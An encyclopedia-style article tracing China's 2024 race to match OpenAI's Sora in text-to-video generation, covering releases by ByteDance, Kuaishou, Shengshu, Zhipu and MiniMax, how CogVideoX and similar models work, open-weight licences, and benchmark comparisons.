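# China's 2024 race to match OpenAI's Sora in video generation

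## Sora's preview and the Chinese releases that followed

On 15 February 2024 OpenAI, the American company behind ChatGPT, showed Sora, a model that generated videos up to a minute long from written descriptions. The company did not let the public use it. Several Chinese firms already had video models, but none matched Sora's clips in length or detail. Over the next seven months five firms released rivals: ByteDance, which owns TikTok; Kuaishou, which runs a large Chinese short-video app; and the startups Shengshu, Zhipu and MiniMax. OpenAI did not open Sora to paying customers until 9 December 2024. By then at least six Chinese services were open to the public in China, and at least three of them also accepted users from abroad.

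A text-to-video model produces a video clip from a written description, and often from a starting image as well. Sora is a diffusion model, trained to remove noise from video. It generates a clip by starting from random noise and removing it step by step. It does this with a transformer, the type of network behind large language models, which splits its input into small blocks and computes how the blocks relate to one another. OpenAI kept Sora's weights, or parameters, closed, while some Chinese developers released models with open weights, which anyone may download and run, subject to a licence.

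Much of the confusion about who was ahead in 2024 came from comparing one firm's preview with another firm's public release. In a preview, the developer shows selected clips, but the public cannot use the model. After a public release, anyone in a given country can sign up.

### The preview

The announcement page, OpenAI's *Sora*, displayed clips that the company said came directly from the model without modification. OpenAI had chosen which clips to show, and outsiders could not know how many failed attempts lay behind each successful one. OpenAI gave access to red teamers, who probe a system for ways it could cause harm, and to some visual artists, designers and filmmakers. The page listed some faults, including that the model might show a person biting into a cookie without leaving a bite mark and could mix up left and right.

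OpenAI gave no launch date for Sora. According to Axios' *OpenAI joins race to make videos from text prompts* (2024), a spokesperson said the company had no plan to make it broadly available soon because it was still working on how to handle misinformation, hateful content, bias and the labelling of output. OpenAI's *Video generation models as world simulators* (2024), a technical report published the same day as the preview, gave competitors little to copy because it described the general method but left out the details of the model and its implementation.

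### Reaction in China

When OpenAI previewed Sora, it was already 16 February in China, and Chinese accounts often use that date. By 21 February, the question of whether Sora had once again widened the gap between Chinese and American AI was trending on Weibo, the country's largest Twitter-style platform. *Sora's Surge* (Shan, 2024), a commentary from the National University of Singapore, describes a new wave of anxiety at technology companies that had spent the previous year trying to catch up with ChatGPT. *OpenAI's Sora pours 'cold water' on China's AI dreams* (Feng and Jiang) reports that Zhou Hongyi, founder of the security firm 360, likened Sora to a "barrel of cold water poured down China's head". The government reacted within days. The commission that supervises state-owned companies urged the firms under central control to take a lead on AI and designated ten of them as champions,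 without naming them.

Much of the talk was about chips. American export controls barred Chinese companies from buying Nvidia's most advanced graphics processors, which firms use to train large models. In March, the business magazine Caixin judged that computing power was the main bottleneck and that no Chinese company had the scale to compete directly with Sora (Caixin's *Sora Takes Another Step Forward* (2024)). Zhou, an executive, gave a rough estimate of 500,000 such processors in all of China, while a single American company like Meta or Microsoft might buy millions. OpenAI had not disclosed how much computing power Sora had needed, so the belief that Chinese firms could not build a rival rested partly on analogy with ChatGPT. Shan reasoned that Sora had probably needed more computing power than ChatGPT.

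Chinese firms already had video models when OpenAI previewed Sora. Baidu had introduced UniVG in January 2024, ByteDance had MagicVideo-V2, and Tencent had VideoCrafter2, which made clips of a few seconds. But ByteDance said that Boximator, its tool for controlling the motion of people and objects in generated video, was in its infancy and had "a big gap with leading video generation models" in image quality, fidelity and duration, according to the South China Morning Post's *AI takes priority at TikTok owner ByteDance*. A ByteDance researcher had already told the Chinese outlet The Paper much the same, as Shi (2024) noted on 21 February in *ByteDance’s AI Video Creator Lags Behind Overseas Rivals, Report Says*. A source close to ByteDance told the South China Morning Post that its founder, Zhang Yiming, and other influential figures there regarded AI as a battle the company must not lose.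 Within days of the preview, Chinese media reported that Jiang Lu, who had led video generation research at Google, had joined ByteDance.

Other large firms held back, at least in public. On an earnings call on 28 February, Baidu's chief executive, Robin Li, spoke of an "application-driven" approach to video models. After watching firms spend on chatbots for a year, investors wanted to know where the revenue would come from, and nobody had a clear commercial use for a model so costly to run.

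The bold promises came from startups that were raising money. Two of them announced new funding on 11 and 12 March. *OpenAI's Sora Dazzles* (Du and Guan, 2024) reports that Aishi pledged to overtake Sora's then-current level within three to six months, and Shengshu pledged to match it within the year. Aishi, whose English name is AIsphere, raised just over 100 million yuan (about US$14 million). According to Feng's *A Chinese generative AI start-up*, the venture firm Fortune Capital led the round, and Aishi's founder, Wang Changhu, is a former ByteDance executive. Scientists from Tsinghua University's Institute for Artificial Intelligence had founded Shengshu a year earlier. It raised several hundred million yuan from a group that included Qiming Venture Partners, Baidu Ventures and Zhipu, which would soon become a competitor. Caixin's *New Funding Flows In for China Startup Rivaling OpenAI’s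 Sora* (2024) reports a further round in June.

Aishi's model PixVerse had been open to users outside China since January 2024, a month before OpenAI previewed Sora, and the company launched a version for the Chinese market on 11 March. The clips lasted only a few seconds, according to TechNode's *Chinese GenAI venture raises $14 million, claims itself akin to Sora* (2024). In 2026 the company raised US$300 million, which Yicai Global's *AIsphere Raises USD300 Million, Most by a Chinese Text-to-Video Startup, Report Says* called a record for a Chinese text-to-video startup.

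### The releases in order

All dates below are in 2024. A dash means that the launch coverage gave no date or figure.

| Model or service | Unveiled | Open in China | Open abroad | Clip length claimed | Clip length served |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PixVerse (Aishi) | January | 11 March (beta) | January | — | a few seconds |
| Sora (OpenAI) | 15 February | not offered | 9 December, except UK, Switzerland and European Economic Area | 60 s | 5 s or 20 s, by plan |
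| Dreamina/Jimeng (ByteDance) | late March | May (desktop), 31 July (Android) | not by mid-September | 3–6 s | 3 s free, up to 12 s |
| Vidu (Shengshu) | 27 April | about 1 August | — | 16 s | 4 s or 8 s |
| Kling (Kuaishou) | 6 June | July | 24 July | 2 minutes | up to 10 s |
| Ying (Zhipu) | late July | late July | — | 6 s | 6 s |
| Hailuo video-01 (MiniMax) | 31 August | 31 August | by mid-September | 6 s | 6 s |
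| PixelDance (ByteDance) | 24 September | still to come in mid-November | — | 10 s | — |
| Seaweed (ByteDance) | 24 September | invited testers only at launch | — | up to 30 s | — |

ByteDance moved first. In late March it unveiled a text-to-video model on its web platform Dreamina that made clips of only three to six seconds. Dreamina and Jimeng are the same product. Pandaily's *CapCut’s New Brand Dreamina Launches AI Video Editing Feature* reported that the team behind ByteDance's video editor CapCut launched it as Dreamina, then gave it the Chinese name Jimeng, "immediate dream", when it fully opened the image and video functions. CapCut's international site kept the English name, and Dreamina (2026) was still announcing new models there in July 2026. English-language coverage in 2024 used both names, which can make them look like two services.

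Sources also disagree about when Jimeng launched, mainly because they count different versions. Feng's *TikTok owner ByteDance revs up nascent market for Sora-style services* dates the desktop version to May and the Android app to 31 July, with release on Apple's mainland store following in August. A free user could make 26 videos or 80 images. *ByteDance joins OpenAI’s Sora rivals with AI video app launch* (2024), a Reuters story in the Cyprus Mail, lists paid rates of 69 yuan (US$9.65) a month on subscription, 79 yuan for a single month or 659 yuan a year, for about 168 videos a month. Each video costs roughly 0.4 yuan at the monthly subscription rate.

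The Star's *Chinese AI firms fight to stand out from rivals in text-to-video market* reported that Jimeng could generate clips of up to 12 seconds in August, the longest of the four Chinese services it compared. KrASIA's *ByteDance enters AI video race with Doubao’s PixelDance and Seaweed* called early feedback lukewarm and quoted a user who found it "outrageous" to charge non-members for anything over three seconds when the product was so average. In March 2025, however, Jimeng had 8.93 million monthly users to Kling's 1.8 million, according to figures from the research firm QuestMobile in Caixin's *AI Video Is Becoming a Sector to Watch in China* (2025).

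Shengshu and Tsinghua University presented Vidu on 27 April at the Zhongguancun Forum, a technology conference in Beijing. Xinhua's *China-developed text-to-video large AI model unveiled in Beijing* (2024) described 16-second videos at 1080p resolution "with a single click". The public could not yet use the model, but Shengshu had released a handful of demo clips, including a panda playing the guitar and a puppy in a swimming pool. Jiang noted in *China unveils Sora challenger able to produce videos from text* that the claimed length was about a quarter of Sora's. When Vidu opened to the public at the start of August, users could choose between four- and eight-second clips, according to Global Times' *China unveils advanced Text-to-Video AI Models, rivaling OpenAI’s Sora* (2024). The Star gives a range of four to six seconds for Vidu and Ying together. The Global Times figure is probably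 better for Vidu because it describes the options available on launch day, but by either account the longest clips were at most half the length announced in April. Vidu was fast, however, taking about 30 seconds to make a four-second clip, less than most competitors needed.

Kuaishou's Kling changed the tone of the coverage. The company unveiled it on 6 June, claiming it could generate two minutes of video at 1080p, double Sora's one minute, and opened an invitation-only test in its own video-editing app, as Caixin's *Kuaishou Unveils a Rival to Sora That Produces Video From Text* (2024) reported. One sample clip was a two-minute train ride past changing landscapes. People with an invitation could therefore try Kling when hardly anyone outside OpenAI's circle could try Sora.

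According to The Decoder's *Impressive KLING AI video generator now available internationally* (2024), Kuaishou added a web version of Kling in early July that made clips of up to ten seconds. Free users could make three of these clips a day, but registration required a Chinese mobile number. On 24 July the company opened Kling worldwide to anyone with an email address, with no queue, and gave each new user 66 free credits a day. It also announced subscriptions that day, priced from 66 to 7,992 yuan depending on the tier and length of commitment, according to Caixin's *China’s Kuaishou Looks to Cash In on AI-Powered Video Generation* (2024).

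The July version of Kling returned at most ten seconds of video per request. Users could extend a clip they had already made, and *AI-generated content race heating up* (Fan, 2024) puts the limit for extended clips at about three minutes. The two-minute figure still circulated as if it described the product. In September, an industry professional cited it to the Chinese outlet 36Kr as proof that Kling exceeded Sora's limit. As late as May 2025, Caixin described Kling 2.1 as making five-second clips at 1080p.

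Demand was large, though the counts vary. Caixin reported that more than a million people had applied to test Kling by late July. A day later, Fan reported more than 500,000, perhaps from an older company statement. By September, KrASIA reported 2.6 million users and 27 million videos. It also reported that a team of 20 had taken Kling from conception to launch in three months. But Kuaishou said it had spent two years building the computing cluster it used to train its video models, so the three months covers only the last part of the work.

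Zhipu, a Beijing startup better known for its chatbot ChatGLM, released Ying in late July, a few days before Vidu opened. Ying made six-second clips at 1440 by 960 pixels in about 30 seconds each. Zhipu released it without a big preview, and the product did what the company claimed. By August, four Chinese services were competing for the same users. The Star found that all four offered free use with longer waits at busy times, and paid plans with shorter waits or sharper video. An employee at one of the firms told the paper that the models did not differ much.

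MiniMax, a startup backed by Alibaba and Tencent, joined them on 31 August, when it presented its model at its first developer conference in Shanghai and immediately made it available on its website. *MiniMax Unveils Its First AI HD Video Generation Model* (Sun, 2024) calls the model abab-video-1 and the website Conch AI, but most English-language coverage settled on video-01 and Hailuo, the Chinese word for conch. Clips ran to six seconds at 1280 by 720 pixels, and the company planned to extend them to ten seconds, according to The Decoder's *Video-01 AI video generator from MiniMax is the latest Sora challenger*. Hailuo was free at first and, unlike Jimeng, available outside China, as ETCentric's *Hailuo AI* (2024) noted in mid-September. By then, clips from it had gone viral abroad.

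ByteDance's second attempt came on 24 September, when its cloud division, Volcano Engine, announced two models, PixelDance and Seaweed. The ByteDance team that built them gives the same date on its page and says both were available for testing "in the enterprise market" (Doubao, 2024). Lv reported in *ByteDance’s Cloud Services Arm Volcano Engine Releases AI Video Generators* that PixelDance could produce 10-second clips and Seaweed clips of up to 30 seconds, and that both would be available in early October.

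Ordinary users waited longer. At launch, only a small group of invited creators had access, through a test version of Jimeng. In mid-November, TechNode's *ByteDance aims to launch video-generating AI model PixelDance* (2024) still described the public opening of PixelDance as a plan that ByteDance hoped to carry out before Sora's release. Caixin reported in 2025 that both models opened to Jimeng users in September 2024, which fits the limited test and not a public release. A specialist in 3D video generation told KrASIA that most companies show their best results, often after several attempts at the same prompt, which is a reason for caution about the September clips and every other preview that year.

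### Sora opens to the public

OpenAI released Sora on 9 December, 298 days after the preview and four and a half months after Kling had opened worldwide. This was a new, faster version called Sora Turbo, and OpenAI's *Sora is here* (2024) sets out the terms. Paying subscribers to ChatGPT Plus and Pro could use it wherever OpenAI offered ChatGPT, except in the United Kingdom, Switzerland and the European Economic Area. It was also unavailable in mainland China, where OpenAI had never offered ChatGPT. Users had to be at least 18, and at launch OpenAI let only a small group of testers upload pictures of people.

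Sora's clips were also shorter at release than in the preview. The maximum was now 20 seconds, a third of the length shown in February, and most subscribers got less. BGR's *OpenAI Finally Releases AI Video Generator Sora To The Public* lists five-second clips at up to 720p for Plus, at US$20 a month, and the full 20 seconds at 1080p for Pro, at US$200. Plus included up to 50 videos a month at the lowest resolution, or about 40 cents each if the whole subscription is counted towards Sora, compared with about 6 cents for a clip on Jimeng. However, the US$20 also paid for ChatGPT. Plus subscribers in December got shorter clips than free Kling users had in July.

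OpenAI conceded that the released version often produced unrealistic physics and struggled with complex actions over long durations. In March 2026 it announced that it would close Sora, and it did so on 26 April, about sixteen months after the release. *ByteDance Bids for Video Leadership* recounts that the announcement followed reports that daily users had fallen below 500,000 while the service cost an estimated US$1 million a day to run.

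## How the models were built and which were released openly

OpenAI had published only an outline of Sora's method, and most of its Chinese rivals published even less. The main exception in the summer of 2024 was Zhipu, which released the weights of CogVideoX, the model family behind its Ying service. The paper *CogVideoX* (Yang, Teng et al., 2024) describes the design in enough detail to show how a prompt becomes a finished video. Other Chinese developers outlined similar designs, so CogVideoX is a good guide to how this generation of models worked.

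### From pixels to tokens

Ten seconds of video at CogVideoX's highest resolution, 768 by 1,360 pixels at 16 frames a second, contain about 167 million pixels, far too many for a transformer to compare with one another. CogVideoX therefore uses a video autoencoder, a network that compresses video before generation and restores it afterwards. The autoencoder shrinks height and width by a factor of eight each and time by a factor of four, so each cell of compressed video stands for 256 pixels. Storing those pixels takes 768 numbers, three colour values for each pixel, while the cell holds only 16, so the amount of data falls by a factor of 48.

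Yang and colleagues found that an autoencoder that compressed each frame separately, as image generators do, left more flicker in the restored video. Compressing by 16×16×8 made training extremely difficult, even when each cell held 128 numbers. They made their autoencoder causal, so it processes each moment using only that moment and earlier ones.

The model then cuts the compressed video into small blocks, and each block becomes a token. For a ten-second clip the arithmetic runs as follows:

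- Time: 10 seconds × 16 frames = 160 frames, and 160 ÷ 4 = 40
- Height: 768 ÷ 8 = 96
- Width: 1,360 ÷ 8 = 170
- Cells: 40 × 96 × 170 = 652,800
- Tokens, with blocks of 2×2×2 cells: 652,800 ÷ 8 = 81,600

The paper gives the block sizes only as variables, but blocks of two cells in each direction fit its stated maximum of 82,000 tokens. It also lists a sequence length of 700,000 for the last training stages, which is probably the number of cells before they are grouped into blocks.

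ByteDance Seed's *Seaweed-7B* (2025) compares two ways of reaching the same number of tokens. It reports that compressing more in the autoencoder made the model train faster and produce better results than compressing lightly and then merging cells into blocks.

### Inside the transformer

CogVideoX uses a separate language model, Google's T5, to turn the prompt into text tokens. It then joins these to the video tokens in one sequence, so every layer of the transformer can relate words to parts of the video.

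CogVideoX normalises text and video tokens separately because their values can differ greatly in scale. Normalisation rescales the values in each token to a standard range, and in CogVideoX the adjustments also depend on how much noise remains in the video. The model uses most of its other weights for both kinds of token. A rival design, MMDiT, gives text and images separate weights throughout, which takes many more parameters. In a test on 500 videos, CogVideoX's design beat both an MMDiT with the same number of parameters and a version without separate normalisation.

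Attention is the step in which a transformer compares tokens with one another. To save computing power, many earlier video models split it in two, comparing tokens first within each frame and then at the same position in different frames. If a person's head moves between two frames, such a model cannot link the two positions directly and has to pass the information through patches of background. CogVideoX compares every token with every other, across all frames at once. When Yang and colleagues replaced this with the split version, quality was much worse early in training, and the training was unstable and prone to collapse. They suspected the problems would be worse in larger models.

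ByteDance's researchers found that full attention had a smaller advantage over a milder shortcut, which alternated full attention with attention within single frames. Full attention gave a lower training error when computing power was plentiful, but human raters saw only a marginal improvement in clips made from text. It helped more when the model animated a starting image, making the motion more natural. Full attention was therefore probably a sound choice for CogVideoX, but the collapse of one split design does not show that every video model needs it.

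Full attention also takes a lot of computation. With 81,600 video tokens, each layer makes about 6.7 billion comparisons. A 20-second clip has twice as many tokens and needs four times as many comparisons, about 26.6 billion. The larger CogVideoX model has 42 layers and runs all of them at each of 50 steps. Other parts of the computation only double when the clip's length doubles, so the total increases by a factor of between two and four. This helps explain why firms that had advertised long clips offered the public much shorter ones.

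Yang and colleagues measured running time and memory use on an H800, a version of Nvidia's H100 processor made for Chinese customers. One pass through the network at low resolution took 0.41 seconds with full attention and 0.38 with the split version. For a five-second clip at the highest resolution, one pass took 9.60 seconds with full attention and 4.17 with the split version. Generating that clip with the larger model took 500 seconds and 76 gigabytes of memory, nearly all that the chip has. A six-second clip at 480 by 720 pixels took 113 seconds. Ying returned clips with a larger picture in about 30 seconds, so Zhipu must have used several chips per clip, fewer steps or some other shortcut. ByteDance used one such shortcut, training a version of Seaweed-7B to work in 12 passes through the network, where Alibaba's Wan 2.1 needed 100. Seaweed finished in 30 seconds on a single H100, while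 Wan took half an hour.

### Learning to remove noise

During training, the developers add random noise to a compressed video and teach the network to tell the noise from the video. Yang and colleagues start from the standard formula for the error that training must reduce:

L(θ) = E ‖ ε − ε_θ( √ᾱ_t · x₀ + √(1 − ᾱ_t) · ε, t ) ‖²

Here x₀ is the clean compressed video, ε is random noise of the same shape, and the noise level t is a random whole number between 1 and T. ᾱ_t sets how much of the original remains at that level. It is close to 1 when t is small and falls towards 0 as t rises. The expression in brackets is a blend of video and noise. The network ε_θ, with parameters θ, receives this blend and the noise level and predicts the noise. The double bars and the square denote the sum of squared errors, and E is the average over many videos, noise samples and noise levels. The formula leaves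 out the prompt, which the network also receives.

CogVideoX is trained to predict v = √ᾱ_t · ε − √(1 − ᾱ_t) · x₀, a mix of the noise ε and the clean video x₀, rather than the noise alone. At the highest noise level, CogVideoX sets ᾱ_t to exactly 0, so the input is pure noise. The mixed target makes the network predict the video at that level, where a network trained to predict only the noise could copy its input and learn nothing.

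At each step of generation, the model estimates what a clean video matching the prompt would look like and removes some of the noise. After the last step, the autoencoder turns the cells back into pixels.

### Data, captions and training stages

Yang and colleagues trained CogVideoX on about 35 million clips averaging six seconds, or roughly 58,000 hours of video. They added 2 billion still images from two public web collections, LAION-5B and COYO-700M, and treated each as a one-frame video.

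The team labelled 20,000 videos by hand and used them to train six filters for selecting clips. The filters rejected heavily edited videos, clips without connected motion, poor camera work, lectures, screens full of text and recordings of phone or computer screens. They were right between 89 and 99 per cent of the time on test videos. The team also scored every clip for motion and visual appeal.

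Most online video has no accurate description, so the CogVideoX team used AI models to recaption its training clips. One model wrote a short caption for each clip, while another described a frame from every two seconds in detail. OpenAI's GPT-4 then merged the frame descriptions into a single caption. Running GPT-4 on millions of clips would have been slow, so the team trained Meta's open Llama 2 on about 50,000 examples to take over the merging. They later built a single model that captioned videos directly, and released it along with CogVideoX. When a user types a short prompt, a language model expands it into the same detailed style.

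The team trained the model at increasing resolutions, with 400,000 steps at up to 256 by 384 pixels, 220,000 at 480 by 720 and 120,000 at 768 by 1,360, where clips ran to ten seconds. For the last 10,000 steps, the team used only the best fifth of the data, because the rest still contained subtitles and watermarks, which the model had learned to reproduce. The model then stopped reproducing them, but its understanding of prompts weakened slightly.

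Yang and colleagues named their image collections but not the source of their video clips. They also did not report the total computing power they used.

### What Shengshu, Kuaishou and ByteDance disclosed

Shengshu built Vidu on a different transformer, U-ViT. According to its developers' technical report, *Vidu* (2024), the model also compresses video with an autoencoder and cuts it into three-dimensional blocks. But it treats the noise level as a token alongside the text and video, while CogVideoX uses the noise level to adjust normalisation. U-ViT also has long skip connections, which carry the output of early layers straight to late ones. These help preserve fine detail that the layers in between might lose.

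Shengshu has stressed that U-ViT is older than Sora's architecture, the diffusion transformer (DiT). Researchers at Tsinghua put U-ViT online in September 2022, about three months before the American paper that introduced DiT. William Peebles, one of its two authors, later helped lead the work on Sora. Both papers were about still images, though, so U-ViT's earlier date does not show that Shengshu was ahead in video. Vidu's developers trained their own captioning model and used it to label every training video, but they did not disclose Vidu's size, the amount of data or the computing power.

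Kuaishou disclosed less about Kling. At launch, it described a diffusion transformer with its own video autoencoder and joint attention across space and time, the same basic design as CogVideoX. It did not publish the model's size or training data. Kuaishou hosts one of China's largest collections of user videos, an obvious possible source, but it did not say whether it had trained Kling on them.

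ByteDance disclosed more in 2025, but about a research model, Seaweed-7B, rather than the Seaweed service it had announced the previous September. Lu Jiang, the former Google researcher, was one of the research leads. The model has about 7 billion parameters and took 665,000 H100 hours to train, or 1,000 chips for just under 28 days. At US$2 per chip-hour, a plausible rental price in 2025, that comes to about US$1.3 million. The whole project cost more, because the team also trained other versions to compare designs and had to pay for salaries and data. A thousand chips is a tiny fraction of Zhou Hongyi's rough estimate for China as a whole, and Meta used more than 6,000 H100s for its MovieGen model.

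Seaweed-7B's training data was on the order of 100 million clips averaging eight seconds, roughly four times as many hours of video as CogVideoX had. ByteDance's researchers wrote only that the raw video came from "diverse sources", but they also used the videos' metadata to label clips by type, and one type was user-generated content. The collection therefore seems to have included people's uploads to a platform the researchers did not name.

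### Open weights and their licences

Zhipu's releases continued earlier work at Tsinghua, where researchers published CogVideo in 2022. CogVideo generated video tokens in sequence, much as a chatbot generates words. Four of its five authors also worked on CogVideoX. After OpenAI previewed Sora, the startup HPC-AI Tech set out to reproduce it openly with Open-Sora in March 2024, and a Peking University laboratory and its partners did the same with Open-Sora-Plan in April.

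The earlier Open-Sora 1.2 and CogVideoX lagged well behind Tencent's HunyuanVideo in ByteDance's tests of how faithfully autoencoders restored video, with error scores of 47 and 6.1 against 1.8. Open-Sora was at a disadvantage because it compressed video four times as much as the other two, but its errors still matter, since restoration quality limits how good a generated clip can look.

The CogVideoX versions that Zhipu released openly in August 2024 made six-second clips at 720 by 480 pixels. The ten-second version followed in November. The main Chinese releases since then have been larger, and some have had much stricter licences. Apache 2.0, listed in the table, is a standard licence that allows almost any use, including commercial use.

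| Model | Developer | Weights opened | Parameters | Main licence limits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CogVideoX-2B | Zhipu | August 2024 | 2 billion | Apache 2.0 |
| CogVideoX-5B | Zhipu | August 2024 | 5 billion | commercial users must register |
| HunyuanVideo | Tencent | December 2024 | 13 billion | excludes the EU, UK and South Korea; very large services need permission |
| Wan 2.1 | Alibaba | February 2025 | 1.3 and 14 billion | Apache 2.0 |
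| HunyuanVideo 1.5 | Tencent | November 2025 | 8.3 billion | excludes the EU, UK and South Korea |
| H3 | MiniMax | August 2026 | 33 billion | excludes the US, EU, UK and South Korea; firms with over US$20 million in revenue need permission |

Tencent's standard licence for HunyuanVideo excludes some places, so someone in Paris or Seoul can download the model but has no right to use it under that licence. HunyuanVideo 1.5 was smaller than its predecessor, so it could run on a good consumer graphics card.

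Kuaishou, ByteDance, Shengshu and MiniMax did not release the weights of the models behind their 2024 video services. Customers could use the models only through the firms' apps, websites and paid APIs, so the firms could charge for each clip and decide which prompts to refuse.

MiniMax changed course in 2026 with H3, the successor to its Hailuo models, as 凤凰网科技's *MiniMax发布全模态生成模型H3* (2026) reported at launch. It opened the weights on 3 August, according to 第一财经's *通用视频模型MiniMax H3正式开源* (2026). H3 generates sound and picture together in clips of up to 15 seconds. But MiniMax withheld the part that produces H3's sharpest video and the part that prepares prompts and reference material for the model, as The Decoder's *China's MiniMax H3 is the first open model* points out. People who run H3 on their own machines get at most 768p.

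Users complained about the licence as soon as they read it. In *People in the United States of America can't use this model*, a post on the model-sharing site Hugging Face, Shinku quoted the clause on "Excluded Territories" and asked whether it really ruled out the whole country. It does, unless MiniMax grants a separate licence. The company has blamed unsettled regulation in the excluded territories, since it cannot control how others alter or deploy a downloaded model.

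The separate licences are also a source of income. *英伟达团队下场！国产视频模型开源，硅谷公司上门谈授权* (江, 2026), a rather promotional article in the Chinese technology press, reports that a team linked to Nvidia has built a tool on H3 that raises video to 2K and 4K resolution, under a licence from MiniMax. The American video company Pika has trained a version that needs fewer steps. The article also counts more than 24 million downloads in a little over three weeks, but such totals include repeat and automated downloads and are a poor measure of how many people use the model.

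By late 2026, many Chinese video models had open weights, but several of the leading ones did not. *Sol-H3* (2026), a paper on running H3 faster, lists prominent open models including the CogVideo family, both versions of HunyuanVideo, Wan, and LongCat-Video from the delivery company Meituan. Kling and ByteDance's Seedance 2.5 are closed. Alibaba had released Wan 2.1 openly on generous terms, and it put Wan 3.0 into public testing in August 2026. 第一财经's *阿里视频大模型Wan3.0开启公测* (2026) lists the apps that offer Wan 3.0 and a paid interface at 0.3 to 1.2 yuan per second of video, but no weights to download.

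MAGI-2, which the startup Sand.ai launched in November, may become the largest open release. It has 480 billion parameters, over 14 times as many as H3, and took first place in a ranking of models that animate a starting image. According to 量子位's *顶尖商用级AI视频每秒只要5毛！中国开源新势力拿下全球第一* (2026), Sand.ai said at launch that it planned to open the weights as soon as possible.

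## How close the Chinese models came to Sora, and how fast

For most of 2024, anyone comparing a Chinese model with Sora had only the clips OpenAI had published. Rival developers could run OpenAI's prompts through their own models and compare the results, but they could not test Sora on their own prompts until its release on 9 December.

### Vidu and the sceptics

Shengshu's developers made the boldest early claim, calling their model "on par with Sora" in their technical report, *Vidu*. As evidence, they ran two of OpenAI's published prompts through Vidu, one for a camera circling a stack of old televisions and one for a white SUV climbing a dirt road, and printed frames from both models' clips side by side. They gave no scores and did not say how many attempts each Vidu clip took. Still frames also hide flicker and jerky motion, two common faults in generated video.

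Further on, the developers were more cautious, writing that Vidu was comparable to Sora "to some extent", that it sometimes got details wrong, and that interactions between its subjects could break the laws of physics. Zhipu later showed CogVideoX clips made from almost the same two prompts. Developers who know the test prompts in advance can keep generating clips until they get a good one.

In spring 2024, a commenter on LessWrong, a web forum where AI is often discussed, rejected the idea that China already had a Sora clone. The commenter described Vidu as another in a long line of video models that included Google's Imagen Video and Phenaki, and said its samples were clearly worse than Sora's, even though they relied heavily on easy shots that pan over a still scene. The commenter had heard for almost a decade that Chinese labs were about to overtake Western ones, and had regularly asked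 on Twitter for three Chinese results as good as the best Western work, but had received about one convincing answer.

The judgement on Vidu has held up fairly well. Nothing in Shengshu's paper refuted it, and the version the company released in August made clips of eight seconds at most. The broader claim that Chinese labs never deliver looked doubtful by the end of the summer and was wrong about video by 2026. The commenter had a point about who was leading in 2024, since the Chinese firms were trying to match the standard OpenAI had set.

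### Outsiders try Kling

Kuaishou let people outside the company test Kling in June, and Zeyi Yang (2024) tried it for MIT Technology Review's newsletter on China. Yang prompted Kling for scenes from Sora's demos, including a woman walking through neon-lit Tokyo and a cat running through a garden, and for an astronaut riding a horse in space. Each clip took about three minutes to generate.

The clips mostly followed the prompts, and the physics seemed right. Leaves ruffled realistically, and the Earth came into view behind the astronaut as the horse turned. But the picture was blurry and grainy even at 720p, Kling sometimes left out a major part of the request, and no clip was longer than five seconds. When Yang asked Kling to show what society would look like once anyone could make videos, the hands in the clip were impressive, but the clip did not answer the question.

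Yang considered it unfair to compare these clips with Sora's demos, because OpenAI had picked its clips by hand, while these were first attempts, mostly made without the extra keywords people use to improve results. But Kling had the easier task because its clips were shorter. A professor at Tsinghua University told Yang that longer videos are more likely to contain inconsistencies, so a consistent five-second clip is weaker evidence of a model's ability than a consistent one-minute clip.

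Guizang, an AI artist in Beijing who had compared many Kling clips with Sora's, thought Kling simulated the physical world well and fell short mainly in composition and colour, but expected Kuaishou to fix both quickly.

MiniMax's model got a similar reception in September. *Forget Sora*, a Tom's Guide review, placed it level with Kling and two American services, Runway Gen-3 and Luma's Dream Machine, but found it a smaller advance than MiniMax's promotional film suggested. That month The Decoder still described Sora as the industry benchmark, "at least according to demos and reports".

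### Scores from Meta and Zhipu

Meta published a much larger comparison in October 2024, when it introduced its own video model in *Movie Gen* (2024). Raters compared pairs of clips made from the same prompt, one by Movie Gen and one by a competitor. Meta took the majority verdict of three raters on most questions and of six on realism and aesthetics. It reported each result as a net win rate, the percentage of comparisons Movie Gen won minus the percentage it lost, so a negative figure means the competitor did better.

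| What raters judged | Movie Gen against Sora | Movie Gen against Kling 1.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Overall quality | 8.23 | 3.87 |
| Consistency between frames | 8.22 | 13.5 |
| Naturalness of motion | 4.43 | 0.52 |
| Amount of motion | 8.86 | −10.04 |
| Match to the prompt | 17.72 | −1.99 |
| Realism | 11.62 | 37.09 |
| Aesthetics | 6.45 | 26.88 |

Movie Gen's lead over both Sora and Kling 1.5 was small. Leaving ties aside, its net win rate of 8.23 per cent against Sora means it won about 54 comparisons in 100, and its 3.87 per cent against Kling 1.5 means it won about 52. Meta also had raters judge the same 381 prompts four times, and the overall result varied with a standard deviation of 5.07 points. Meta treated any smaller lead as a draw, so it counted Kling 1.5 as level with Movie Gen and Sora as moderately behind.

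Meta used different prompts for the two tests, so the 4.36-point difference between the figures does not show that Kling was better than Sora by that amount. For Kling, Meta used 1,003 prompts of its own, while for Sora it had to use the 158 prompts whose clips OpenAI had published. With so few clips, a net win rate of 8.23 per cent amounts to 13 more wins than losses.

OpenAI had also selected those clips. To compensate, Meta's researchers generated five Movie Gen clips for each Sora prompt and picked the best by hand. The test still favored Sora if OpenAI had chosen each clip from dozens of attempts, but it favored Movie Gen if OpenAI had chosen from two or three. Kling's clips, which Meta collected on 25 September, were unselected.

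No rater compared a Kling clip directly with a Sora clip. Both models lost narrowly to Movie Gen, but the detailed scores suggest they did so for quite different reasons. Against Movie Gen, Kling did much better than Sora at following prompts and producing plenty of motion, but much worse on realism and aesthetics. Meta's researchers noted that Kling's motion was sometimes unnaturally large and distorted. Kling's weakness in aesthetics fits Guizang's view, though Sora may have scored better there partly because OpenAI chose attractive clips. Rough parity overall is a reasonable but unproven reading of Meta's figures.

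The comparison with the American services already available to the public is firmer, because Meta tested them on the same 1,003 prompts as Kling. Movie Gen beat Runway Gen-3 by 35 points and Luma's model by 61, but Kling 1.5 by only 4. So by late September, Kling was probably well ahead of both Runway and Luma.

Zhipu ran a smaller test comparing its open CogVideoX-5B with the July version of Kling. A panel scored clips from 100 prompts 0, 0.5 or 1 on each of four criteria.

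| Criterion | Kling (July 2024) | CogVideoX-5B |
|---|---|---|
| Stability and consistency | 0.638 | 0.722 |
| Following the prompt | 0.367 | 0.495 |
| Physics | 0.561 | 0.667 |
| Quality of single frames | 0.668 | 0.712 |
| Sum of the four | 2.234 | 2.596 |
| Total printed by Zhipu | 2.17 | 2.74 |

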